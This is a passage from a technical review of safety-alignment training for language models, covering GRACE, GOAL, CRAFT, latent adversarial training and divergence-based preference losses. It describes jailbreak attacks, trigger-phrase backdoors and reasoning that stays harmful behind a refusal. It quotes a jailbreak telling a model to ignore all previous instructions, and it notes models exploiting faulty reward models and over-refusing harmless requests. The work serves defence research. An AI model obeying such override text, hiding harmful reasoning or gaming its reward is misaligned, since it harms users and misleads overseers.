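where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\rho = 1$ this is DPO with $\beta = 1$, and at $\rho = 0$ the reference model has no influence. Suppose the reference model finds the harmful answer 20 times as likely as the refusal, and the model in training now finds them equally likely. With $\rho = 1$, the loss is already down to 0.05 and training has almost stopped, although the model would still give the harmful answer as often as the refusal. With $\rho = 0.5$, the loss is 0.20, so training keeps pushing towards the refusal. Khanna and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best.

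The other two terms act on the pooled vectors of a safe response, an unsafe response and a jailbreak response, written $\tilde h_s$, $\tilde h_u$ and $\tilde h_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sep}} = \max(0,\, M - \lVert \tilde h_s - \tilde h_u\rVert) + \max(0,\, M - \lVert \tilde h_s - \tilde h_j\rVert)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{merge}} = \max(0,\, \lVert \tilde h_u - \tilde h_j\rVert - \delta)$$

The separation term pushes both kinds of harmful response, unsafe and jailbreak, at least $M = 2$ away from the safe one. The merging term pulls the two harmful responses together until they are within $\delta = 1$ of each other. This is meant to place a jailbreak response where the model represents openly harmful text, however innocent the jailbreak's wording. If the safe response is 1.5 from the unsafe one and 0.5 from the jailbreak, and the two harmful responses are 1.8 apart, the separation term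 is $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$ and the merging term is 0.8.

Khanna and colleagues tested GRACE on 17 open models and 12 types of attack and report that it lowered attack success by 35 to 39%. On Vicuna 1.5, an older chat model, the average attack success rate over nine categories of attack fell from 64.8% to 38.7%.

### What GRACE can have changed

These results are hard to explain because GRACE freezes the base model, which therefore computes the same hidden states for the same text before and after training. The two distance terms can change only the layer weights, 32 numbers in Llama 3 8B that determine how GRACE averages the hidden states, although Khanna and colleagues describe GRACE as reshaping the model's internal geometry.

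The averaging also limits how much separation training can produce. Since the weights are positive and add up to one, the pooled vectors of two responses can be no further apart than the responses already were at the layer where they differ most. In ablations consistent with this, Khanna and colleagues scored the separation of safe from jailbreak responses at 1.12 using the last layer alone, 2.71 using a plain average of layers 12 to 20, and 3.81 using the learned weights. The 2.71 describes the original model, since training cannot alter a plain average of a frozen model's states. GRACE seems to have found layers where the responses were already apart.

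Apart from the layer weights, GRACE trains an "alignment head" that "replaces or augments the original decoding layer", but an appendix says that GRACE needs no additional decoders or classifier heads, and another passage says that it leaves generation untouched. If generation is untouched, the attack success rate cannot fall, because the model writes the same text as before. If the head replaces the readout, it could well change the text, but the preference loss trained the head, and the distance terms contributed only by changing the average it receives. The main formula doesn't show which is true, because it assigns probabilities to pooled vectors without defining the probability of a vector.

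Khanna and colleagues removed the distance terms one at a time, but they report only measures of separation for the reduced versions. Reporting attack success for those versions as well could have shown which part of the method mattered.

The training data are another weakness. The safe examples are exam questions from MMLU, the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, and the jailbreaks come from ALKALI. One safe example asks for the capital of Hungary, and one jailbreak tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and explain how to disable a school firewall. Layer weights that distinguish exam questions from commands would satisfy the separation term without capturing anything about harm. ALKALI also supplied the test prompts, and training stopped when attack success on an unspecified set of prompts levelled off. Khanna and colleagues say that they trained on only some families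 of attack and that the reduction in attack success held for the others, but they don't list which families they trained on.

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper defines its separation score as the distance between two cluster centres divided by the sum of their spreads, so a higher score is better. But in its comparison with DPO, the safe and jailbreak clusters score 2.51 when their centres are 0.57 apart and only 0.27 after GRACE moves them 5.31 apart. These scores were probably calculated with the fraction inverted, as spread divided by distance. Read that way, both imply the same total spread of 1.43, and the inverse of 0.27 is 3.7, close to the 3.81 in the ablation. GRACE may therefore still separate the clusters as reported.

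The headline figure has a similar problem. One passage describes the 35 to 39% reduction as absolute, while the chart of results by model shows relative reductions. For Vicuna, the fall from 64.8% to 38.7% is 26 percentage points, or 40% of the starting rate. The headline figure is probably relative, because the paper reports that GRACE had six to eight times the effect of DPO, and 35 to 39% is roughly seven times DPO's relative reduction of about 5%. Another appendix reports a reduction of up to 30%. Because the mechanism is also unclear, GRACE is better evidence that the middle layers of ordinary models already separate these datasets than that adding distance terms makes a model safer.

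### GOAL: a margin loss for requests that only look harmful

GOAL, the October 2026 method against over-refusal, is a clearer test of adding loss terms, because its training changes the model and its ablation measures behaviour. It uses supervised training on correct responses in place of a preference loss, and adds a contrastive loss to it. Chen and colleagues used only 500 examples: 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that models tend to refuse.

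The contrastive term compares the last-token state of each harmful or harmful-looking request with a stored set of 128 earlier states, balanced between the two classes. It measures similarity by cosine. Two requests of the same class should reach a cosine of at least 0.75, and two of different classes should fall to 0.25 or below. For one request, the loss is

$$\log\!\left[1 + \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}} e^{\gamma\,\alpha_j (s_j - 0.25)} \sum_{k\in\mathcal{P}} e^{-\gamma\,\alpha_k (s_k - 0.75)}\right],$$

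where $s$ is the cosine, $\mathcal{N}$ holds the stored states of the other class, $\mathcal{P}$ holds those of the same class, and $\gamma = 80$. The weights $\alpha$ grow as a pair gets further from its target. A harmful and a harmless request with a cosine of 0.6 contribute an exponent of about 24 to the first sum, and a pair at 0.3 contributes about 2. The loss therefore concentrates on the harmless requests that the model confuses most with harmful ones.

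Although the loss applies to the last layer, GOAL trains only a block of middle layers, 12 to 22 in Llama 2 7B Chat. The layers above stay frozen so that training cannot meet the target by adjusting the final layers. With the middle block trained, the model complied with 77.0% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that models often refuse wrongly. When Chen and colleagues trained layers 23 to 32 instead, it complied with 56.0%. Training all 32 layers did no better than the middle block on that test.

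The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The first four columns show the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered, and the last shows its safety score on JailbreakBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-5.1 judged the responses. In the projection, GOAL removes refusal directions from the gradients of harmless requests.

| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | CoCoNot | Safety |
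|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 96 |
| Supervised only | 89.8 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 96 |
| Supervised and contrastive | 90.7 | 69.0 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 96 |
| Supervised and projection | 92.0 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 88.9 | 95 |
| GOAL, with both | 95.1 | 77.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 96 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary supervised training on the right examples. Adding the contrastive term alone helped a little, with a gain of 0.9 points on XSTest, or about two prompts. The projection helped more, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate gains on all these tests. Chen and colleagues explain that separating the hidden states does not control the supervised gradients, which pull the model towards refusal. A contrastive term could counteract that pull only indirectly, and it would need a large weight that might damage the model's usefulness or safety.

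Across Gemma 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, GOAL scored best or tied for best on 13 of 15 tests of over-refusal. None of the training prompts came from OKTest or CoCoNot, so the gains on those tests don't come simply from training on similar prompts. The effect of the contrastive term itself varied. Adding it to supervised training raised scores on OR-Bench-Hard by 3 to 7 points, but on OKTest it lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score by two points when Chen and colleagues used it without the projection.

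### CRAFT: hidden states as a source of reward

Reasoning models can write harmful text in their reasoning and then refuse in their final answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues call this superficial safety alignment in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (ICML 2026). Their method, CRAFT, first trains a map of safe and unsafe reasoning, then rewards the model for reasoning that falls in the safe part.

To build the map, Luo and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning and pass it through a small network that outputs a vector $z$ of length 1. Each training example has one of three labels. Besides safe and unsafe, there is "rethink", for reasoning that isn't clearly harmful but needs reconsideration. The model assigns the labels itself, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checks them. Each label has a centre $\mu$, a running average of its vectors, and the main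 loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \eta - z\cdot\mu_{\mathrm{safe}} + z\cdot\mu_{\mathrm{unsafe}}\big) + \gamma\,(1 - z\cdot\mu_{\mathrm{rethink}}).$$

The first part is a triplet loss with margin $\eta$, which trains $z$ to be more similar to the safe centre than to the unsafe one. As printed, it suits only safe examples, and the two centres would have to be swapped for unsafe ones. An InfoNCE term brings together two versions of the same reasoning, such as a paraphrase and the original, so that wording matters less. A third term trains a scorer to turn $z$ into a probability of safety, with targets of 0, 0.5 and 1 for unsafe, rethink and safe.

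Luo and colleagues describe rethink as a region between safe and unsafe, but their measurements support this only in part. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, the safe and unsafe centres are 41.8 apart, while the rethink centre is 63.7 from the safe one and 54.1 from the unsafe one. The point nearest the rethink centre on a line from safe to unsafe is 83% of the way along, but the rethink centre is about 53 units from that point, more than the distance between the safe and unsafe centres. Rethink reasoning therefore has features of its own, and pulling a response towards it is not the same as moving it halfway to safety.

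The second stage uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those with above-average reward and lowers that of the others. CRAFT's reward has three parts. One is high when $z$ points towards the safe and rethink centres and away from the unsafe one. Another is $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the probability that the response is safe according to a judge based on StrongREJECT. The last rewards agreement between the hidden state and the text,

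$$R_{\mathrm{cons}} = 1 - |p_z - P|,$$

where $p_z$ is the probability of safety predicted from the hidden state.

Suppose the model writes two refusals to the same request, and the judge gives both $P = 0.95$. The text reward is 0.9 for each, so it does not favour either. If $p_z$ is 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second, the agreement reward is 0.35 for the first and 0.95 for the second, and training favours the second. But an openly harmful response with $P = 0.05$ and $p_z = 0.05$ gets the full agreement reward of 1. Because the agreement reward depends only on how close $P$ and $p_z$ are, the other two parts have to make the model safe.

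Luo and colleagues offer a proof that agreement rules out superficial alignment. They assume that a small change to the model can shift $z$ while leaving the distribution of its outputs unchanged. If $p_z$ and $P$ disagree, such a change could bring them closer and raise the reward, so the model was not at a local optimum. But the improved model would then write the same text as before, including the same reasoning. The proof therefore shows that the scorer's verdict matches the judge's at an optimum, but not that harmful reasoning disappears. Standard GRPO also treats each reward as a fixed number and learns only by making some responses more likely than others. It has no gradient for changing a hidden state while the response stays the same, so it would not take the step on which the proof depends.

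### What CRAFT achieved

The experiments are more informative than the proof. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the DeepSeek series, CRAFT lowered the share of JailbreakBench prompts with harmful reasoning from 69.0% to 5.1%, and the average StrongREJECT score of the final responses from 0.450 to 0.001. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, harmful reasoning fell from 68.7% to 16.5% and the response score from 0.370 to 0.056. Averaged over both models and two benchmarks, the relative reductions were 82.1% for reasoning and 89.6% for responses. (The abstract of *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* on the conference's website gives 79.0% and 87.7%.)

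Average accuracy in mathematics and programming rose by 8%, which Luo and colleagues attribute to extra practice in reasoning during training. They mixed harmless prompts into the training data because training on safety data alone had caused over-refusal, but they do not report testing the finished model for over-refusal.

IPO, a method that uses preferences alone, came close to CRAFT's results. It replaces unsafe steps in the model's reasoning with safety reminders and trains on the resulting preference pairs. (It is unrelated to the DPO variant with the same abbreviation.) On an average of the reasoning and response scores, where lower is safer, IPO brought Qwen from 0.524 to 0.130, while CRAFT reached 0.099. It brought Llama from 0.567 to 0.084, while CRAFT reached 0.062. Training on preference pairs that cover the reasoning thus achieved most of the improvement that CRAFT did, although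 CRAFT's scores were still about a quarter lower.

The ablation makes a stronger case for using hidden states. The table shows the same average for versions of CRAFT on Qwen.

| Version | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.524 |
| Text reward only | 0.423 |
| Without the agreement reward | 0.371 |
| Without the reward for position in the map | 0.353 |
| Without the text reward | 0.279 |
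| Full CRAFT | 0.099 |

Rewarding safe text alone helped little, and less than the two hidden-state rewards did without it. The agreement reward still depends on the judge's verdict on the text, however, so that version did not rely on hidden states alone. The text-only result is also suspiciously poor, since reinforcement learning on a StrongREJECT score should lower that score considerably, but here it fell only from 0.429 to 0.312 on StrongREJECT's own prompts. Luo and colleagues say that their training budget was limited and that longer training helps. The hidden-state rewards may therefore have only sped up learning, by distinguishing between responses that the judge scores alike, to a level of safety that text rewards could also reach.

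How the judges define harm also affects the result. In the paper's example of superficial alignment, a jailbreak asks for a letter calling a colleague's biracial marriage disgusting. The original model repeats the request in its reasoning, calls it deeply harmful and discriminatory, and refuses. CRAFT's version avoids repeating the insult. GPT-4o judged the reasoning and was instructed to flag any text that met criteria such as insults or hate speech. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model no longer quoting the request, which is a smaller change than no longer planning to fulfil it.

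Luo and colleagues used the StrongREJECT score both as a training reward and as the main test of responses, so they repeated the JailbreakBench test with Llama Guard and found similar results. This check is useful, but Llama Guard had also helped validate the labels behind the map. The researchers concede that nobody has tested CRAFT against attacks designed to fool its scorer.

### Latent adversarial training

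Latent adversarial training also starts from the worry that fine-tuning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add a disturbance $\delta$ to the hidden states of a harmful prompt and train the model to refuse anyway. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model below the disturbance and $g_\theta$ the part above it, each training step has two halves:

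$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\ y_{\mathrm{harm}}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\ y_{\mathrm{safe}}\big)$$

The first half finds the disturbance, no longer than $\epsilon$, that makes a particular harmful response most likely. The second trains the model to give the safe response despite that disturbance. Both halves are computed from output probabilities. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* used an older, untargeted version, which finds disturbances that make the desired response unlikely without aiming for a particular harmful one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

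The earlier two-dimensional example, in which the first coordinate of a hidden state is the log-odds that the model answers, helps show how latent adversarial training differs from a separation loss. A harmful request at $(-3, 0)$ gets an answer 5% of the time. An attacker who can move the state by 2 in any direction will move it to $(-1, 0)$, where the model answers 27% of the time. To bring the rate under attack down to 5% with the same readout, training has to move the original state to $(-5, 0)$. Moving it sideways to $(-3, 5)$ would satisfy many separation losses, but the attacker could still reach $(-1, 5)$ and get an answer 27% of the time. Latent adversarial training therefore creates distance only in directions that affect the output.

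Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four evenly spaced layers, such as 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit. They disturbed only the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the model are optimized for different responses. For jailbreaks, they also disturbed the input embeddings and combined the method with refusal training, which raises the probability of a refusal and lowers that of a harmful response, much as DPO does. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct, according to a StrongREJECT judge.

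| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With disturbed embeddings and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the response | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Search for an adversarial suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone removed most of the weakness to three of the attacks, and the disturbances removed most of what was left. The comparison adds both kinds of disturbance at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of disturbing the hidden states. Adding the disturbances also lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, possibly most of them in some cases, so the true success rates may be lower.

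The latent method takes far less compute than the main alternative, which searches for adversarial text during training. For Llama 2 7B, the alternative needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model, and the latent method did as well or better on all but one measure.

The most direct combination with a preference loss was in a different experiment, on removing backdoors, which are trigger phrases planted through the training data that switch a model to harmful behaviour. DPO has trouble removing a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger, because the harmful behaviour never appears on ordinary prompts. Disturbing the hidden states can elicit the behaviour without the trigger, and DPO can then train against it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this greatly improved DPO's ability to remove backdoors. For one model, it also reduced DPO's gain in the quality of ordinary responses,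 with an average reward of 3.08 compared with 3.56 for plain DPO and 2.64 before training. The result supports the idea that a preference loss misses behaviour its data do not elicit. It also shows that changing the hidden states during training can remedy this, even when the loss still scores only the model's outputs.

### Disturbances without a target

Disturbances aimed at a fixed harmful response tend to produce similar behaviour, usually direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or other languages. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), by a different group from GOAL's, generates varied disturbances without specifying any harmful response.

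The method adds each of several directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ in turn to the hidden states at an early layer and records the resulting change in the hidden states at a deeper layer. Averaging this change over a batch of harmful prompts gives one vector $c_k$ for each direction. The method chooses the directions that maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix with columns $c_1, \dots, c_K$.

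The nuclear norm rewards movements that are both large and different from one another. Two movements of length 3 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while two at right angles give 6. The movements are averaged over prompts, so they cancel out when a direction moves different prompts in different ways. After optimisation, some directions led the model to comply directly, and others to answer in code, play a role or switch languages. The model is then trained to refuse harmful prompts under all of these disturbances and to keep its original output probabilities on harmless ones. The attack therefore uses an objective on hidden states, with a push for diversity much like that of a contrastive loss, while the defence uses output probabilities.

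The table compares the method with the targeted version. The attack columns show average StrongREJECT scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The CodeChameleon attack disguises requests as programming tasks. The last column shows the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding OR-Bench requests that the model refused.

| Model and training | Suffix search | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
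| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Targeted | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Target-free | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Target-free | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.3 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Targeted | 9.7 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Target-free | 3.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The difference is largest for CodeChameleon, which the targeted version barely weakened. This fits the explanation that variety matters, because some of the learned directions produce answers in code. On Llama 3, however, the targeted version resisted prompts with worked examples of harmful answers slightly better than the new method did, with a score of 6.8 compared with 7.5 (lower is better).

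Over-refusal on Qwen and Llama roughly doubled with the target-free method and roughly quadrupled with the targeted version. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench that were not in the test. They used the same base models and adapter settings for all methods, but they don't say whether the other methods also had the borderline prompts. Some of the advantage in over-refusal may come from those data.

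To test whether variety was the cause, one experiment compared training with a single targeted disturbance, with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 learned directions, and with all 512. The 64 directions protected Qwen just as well as all 512 did, and both sets protected it better than the single disturbance. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of having more than one direction. A random or deliberately similar set of 64 would have been a better control.

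## The case that preference tuning already separates safe from unsafe

Latent adversarial training makes a model more robust even though its defensive loss is computed only on outputs. Some researchers go further and argue that preference tuning already separates safe and unsafe prompts inside the model, without any perturbation of the hidden states. A model cannot refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones unless it distinguishes them somewhere before its output, so a loss that rewards this behaviour should also produce the separation. On this view, if DPO gives weak results, the cause is the preference pairs or the form of the loss.

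For the last layer, some separation follows from how the readout works. Let $h$ be the vector from which the model predicts the first token of its response. The log-odds that it opens with "Sorry" instead of "Sure" are

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{Sorry})}{\pi(\text{Sure})} = (W_{\text{Sorry}} - W_{\text{Sure}})\cdot h.$$

Suppose "Sorry" is 20 times as likely as "Sure" after a harmful request, and "Sure" is 20 times as likely after a harmless one. The log-odds are then about 3 and −3, so the two final-layer hidden states lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary and are at least $6/\lVert W_{\text{Sorry}} - W_{\text{Sure}}\rVert$ apart, where $W_{\text{Sorry}}$ and $W_{\text{Sure}}$ are the output weight vectors for the two tokens. The bound doesn't apply to lower layers. It also doesn't limit how widely the states for harmful or harmless requests spread, so the gap between the two groups could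 still be small relative to their spread.

Preference tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Using preference methods alone, Alami and colleagues raised the safety score of Falcon 11B, an open model, from 57.64% to 99.90%, as measured by Llama Guard. Its average toxicity score in adversarial tests fell from over 0.6 to under 0.07, though the model got worse at mathematics.

### Preference tuning as divergence estimation

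In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why preference tuning separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. They treat the training data as samples from two distributions, $\mathcal{D}^+$ for prompts with chosen responses and $\mathcal{D}^-$ for prompts with rejected ones.

A divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A large family of them has the form

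$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Take one harmful prompt with only two possible responses. Under $P$, 90% of responses are refusals and 10% are answers, while under $Q$ the figures are 20% and 80%. With $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, the divergence is the total variation distance, which is 0.7 here. With $f(t)=t\ln t$, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is about 1.15.

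Any such divergence is also the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_T\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f^*(T)]\Big\}, \qquad f^*(u) = \sup_t\,\{ut - f(t)\}.$$

$T$ assigns a number to each prompt and response. The expression in braces never exceeds the divergence and equals it for the best $T$, so training $T$ to maximize the expression gives an estimate of the divergence. The theory builds $T$ from the DPO reward, $r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$, so training the language model amounts to training $T$.

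Haldar, Wang and colleagues used this idea to design a new loss, KLDO, from a closely related formula for the KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLDO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[r_\theta] + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[e^{r_\theta}\big]$$

At the start of training, every reward and the loss are zero. In the example, the best rewards are $\ln(0.9/0.2) \approx 1.50$ for refusing and $\ln(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.08$ for answering. With these rewards, the first term of the loss is −1.15 and the second is zero, so the loss equals minus the KL divergence.

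The slides by Haldar and colleagues match existing methods to divergences in the same way. The table also lists each loss's value at its optimum, from Paper Notes' summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. KTO and BCO train on single responses labelled good or bad instead of on pairs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

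| Method | Divergence | Loss at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Total variation | $1 - D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ |
| BCO | Jensen–Shannon | $\ln 4 - 2D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ |
| KLDO | Kullback–Leibler | $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
| DPO | One defined by its own loss | No closed form, only a bound involving $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ |

Binary classifier optimization (BCO) shows the connection most plainly. Ignoring a constant that it subtracts from the rewards, its loss is $-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[\log\sigma(r_\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[\log\sigma(-r_\theta)]$, the standard loss for a classifier that separates samples of $\mathcal{D}^+$ from samples of $\mathcal{D}^-$. DPO fits less neatly because its loss depends on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it does not split into separate averages over $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$.

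*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* uses the formula behind KLDO to interpret both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback as contrastive learning on good and bad responses.

### From ranking responses to classifying prompts

The divergence between the two data distributions is fixed before training begins, so estimating it is of little use in itself. The useful part is the function that the model learns along the way. For KTO, BCO and KLDO, the optimal model has the form

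$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\; h\big(R(x,y)\big), \qquad R(x,y) = \frac{p^+(x,y)}{p^-(x,y)},$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the densities of the two distributions and $h$ never decreases. Responses that are more typical of the chosen data than of the rejected data become more likely. Haldar, Wang and colleagues call this alignment consistency.

To extend this to a judgement about the prompt, they recommend compliance–refusal data, in which the chosen response refuses harmful prompts and complies with harmless ones, and the rejected response does the opposite. If half the prompts are harmful and the model rewards refusals by the same amount whatever the prompt, any gain on the harmful half is lost on the harmless half. The DPO loss then cannot fall below its starting value of $\ln 2$, and the BCO loss cannot fall below $\ln 4$. Training can make progress only if the model's response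 depends on whether the prompt is harmful.

With ordinary preference data, a model can reduce its loss on harmful prompts by refusing more often on all prompts, which is easier than learning to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both responses to a harmless prompt are usually answers, one better than the other, and such pairs don't penalise refusal.

According to Paper Notes, the formal result is that the optimal model assigns a prompt's correct safety label a probability above one half, and that this probability is at least as high with compliance–refusal data as with preference data. A probability above one half may be only slightly better than chance. The theorem applies to the optimum for the training distribution, which real training may not reach, and it concerns probabilities, not the distance between hidden states. There is also no rigorous proof that DPO, the most widely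 used of these methods, is alignment-consistent, so the step from its optimal loss to the classification of prompts remains unproved.

The derivation also lets the reward take any value, but the reward has an upper limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the reference model already gives a particular refusal with probability 0.5, training can at most double that, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the refusal's reward cannot exceed 0.07, far below the 1.50 needed in the worked example. Long responses leave more room for the reward to rise because each exact wording starts out very unlikely.

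### What KLDO and better data achieved

Haldar, Wang and colleagues measure separation with the Bhattacharyya distance between the hidden states of safe and harmful prompts. It is zero when the two clusters coincide and grows as they overlap less. For two normally distributed clusters with the same spread, it equals $d^2/8$, where $d$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B reported in Paper Notes. AdvBench and SALAD are collections of harmful requests.

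| Method | Separation | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62% | 59.13% |
| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96% | 56.90% |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58% | 45.42% |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19% | 49.78% |

Across five models, KLDO had the best average rank at 1.4, just ahead of BCO at 1.6, while DPO came last at 3.8. On this model, however, BCO separated the prompts more than KLDO did and resisted the SALAD requests better.

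The data mattered at least as much as the loss. For the same Qwen model trained with KLDO, replacing ordinary preference data with compliance–refusal data raised separation from 3.34 to 9.19 and the combined robustness score from 60.76 to 92.04. With preference data, KLDO produced less separation than DPO did with compliance–refusal data. On Llama 3.2, the same change in data raised separation from 4.53 to 5.75 and the robustness score from 31.10 to 95.02. The Llama result is stronger evidence that the data matters than that separation is the reason, since robustness rose sharply while separation rose only modestly.

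Weak results with DPO on a general preference dataset are therefore poor evidence that preference losses as a class cannot separate safe from unsafe. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make a model refuse less when both responses in a pair are refusals, which supports the same conclusion.

### Losses built from six divergences

KLDO's designers expected the KL divergence to work well because it stays sensitive when two distributions are already far apart. If the share of refusals rises from 99% to 99.9% among chosen responses and falls from 1% to 0.1% among rejected ones, total variation rises only from 0.98 to 0.998, while the KL divergence rises from 4.5 to 6.9. On this account, the divergence behind DPO saturates as total variation does, which would explain DPO's weak performance.

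*f-GRPO & Beyond*, a follow-up with some of the same authors, complicates this explanation. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) built losses from six divergences and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the compliance–refusal data with three versions of each loss. The first version uses the fixed data, as DPO does. The second, f-GRPO, is on-policy. Like GRPO, it uses responses the model has just written, and it treats those with above-average reward as chosen and the others as rejected. The third is a hybrid that weights the first two equally.

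The table shows a selection of the results. General ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and reasoning.

| Training | Separation | Success of suffix attack | Success on SALAD | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | | | |
| DPO | 5.77 | 37.2% | 78.9% | 47.9 |
| KTO | 5.99 | 21.3% | 68.4% | 48.6 |
| BCO | 8.53 | 14.3% | 45.0% | 48.2 |
| KL, fixed data | 8.29 | 22.1% | 56.5% | 48.8 |
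| Total variation, fixed data | 13.46 | 11.6% | 39.0% | 47.7 |
| Reverse KL, fixed data | 14.34 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 47.1 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$, fixed data | 17.33 | 0.0% | 16.2% | 48.2 |
| Reverse KL, hybrid | 16.65 | 0.0% | 4.8% | 46.6 |
| GRPO, on-policy | 4.62 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 44.3 |

Every trained version separated safe from harmful prompts more than the base model did, although none of the losses used hidden states. The on-policy versions generally separated them least, with scores from 4.02 to 6.44 and the five lowest places among the trained models. Even the base model's score of 2.48 would put the centres of two normal clusters of equal spread about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Pretraining had therefore probably taught the model much of the distinction already.

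The results do not follow the order of sensitivity. Total variation saturates, yet the loss based on it beat the KL loss on separation and both attacks. KTO also corresponds to total variation but separated the prompts less than half as much, so the divergence alone does not determine the outcome. The formulas in *f-GRPO & Beyond* give the same optimal reward for KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, $\ln R$ plus a constant that cancels when the probabilities are normalized. In theory all three losses lead to the same model, but in practice reverse KL left the model far safer than KL did. The differences must arise before training reaches the optimum, and Haldar, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that divergences may differ in how they behave with finite data. The $\chi^2$ loss does have a different optimal reward, $2(R-1)$. For a response 4.5 times as typical of the chosen data as of the rejected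 data, this reward is 7 instead of 1.5.

The on-policy versions probably did badly because of how their answers were rewarded. A program can check a mathematical answer, but for safety the researchers had to use a learned reward model, which can be wrong. Their theory guarantees that on-policy training raises the average reward, so with a faulty reward model it exploits the faults. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO refused even to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint. The hybrid version answered that question and still refused to generate fake credit card numbers. The three tests of general ability do not measure over-refusal directly, so the comparison cannot show whether the safest models in the table also refuse too many harmless requests.

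### Changes on safe prompts

Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, studied four pairs of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, comparing each model after instruction tuning with the same model after preference tuning. They found that preference tuning changed the processing of harmful prompts less than that of other prompts. One would expect the opposite if preference tuning only attached a refusal mechanism to harmful requests.

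They measured how the direction that favours a particular response turns from layer to layer. For each prompt and layer $l$, they applied the final readout to the hidden state, as if the later layers did not exist, and computed the gradient

$$v_l(x) = \nabla_{h_l(x)} \log p_l(y|x),$$

where $y$ is the first token of the benchmark's reference response. This is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the probability of $y$ fastest. They took the angle between the directions at each pair of neighbouring layers and summarised the turning as "torsion". The table shows how much preference tuning changed it.

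| Model | Change on safe prompts | Change on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.0059 | 0.0042 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0078 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0024 | 0.0016 |
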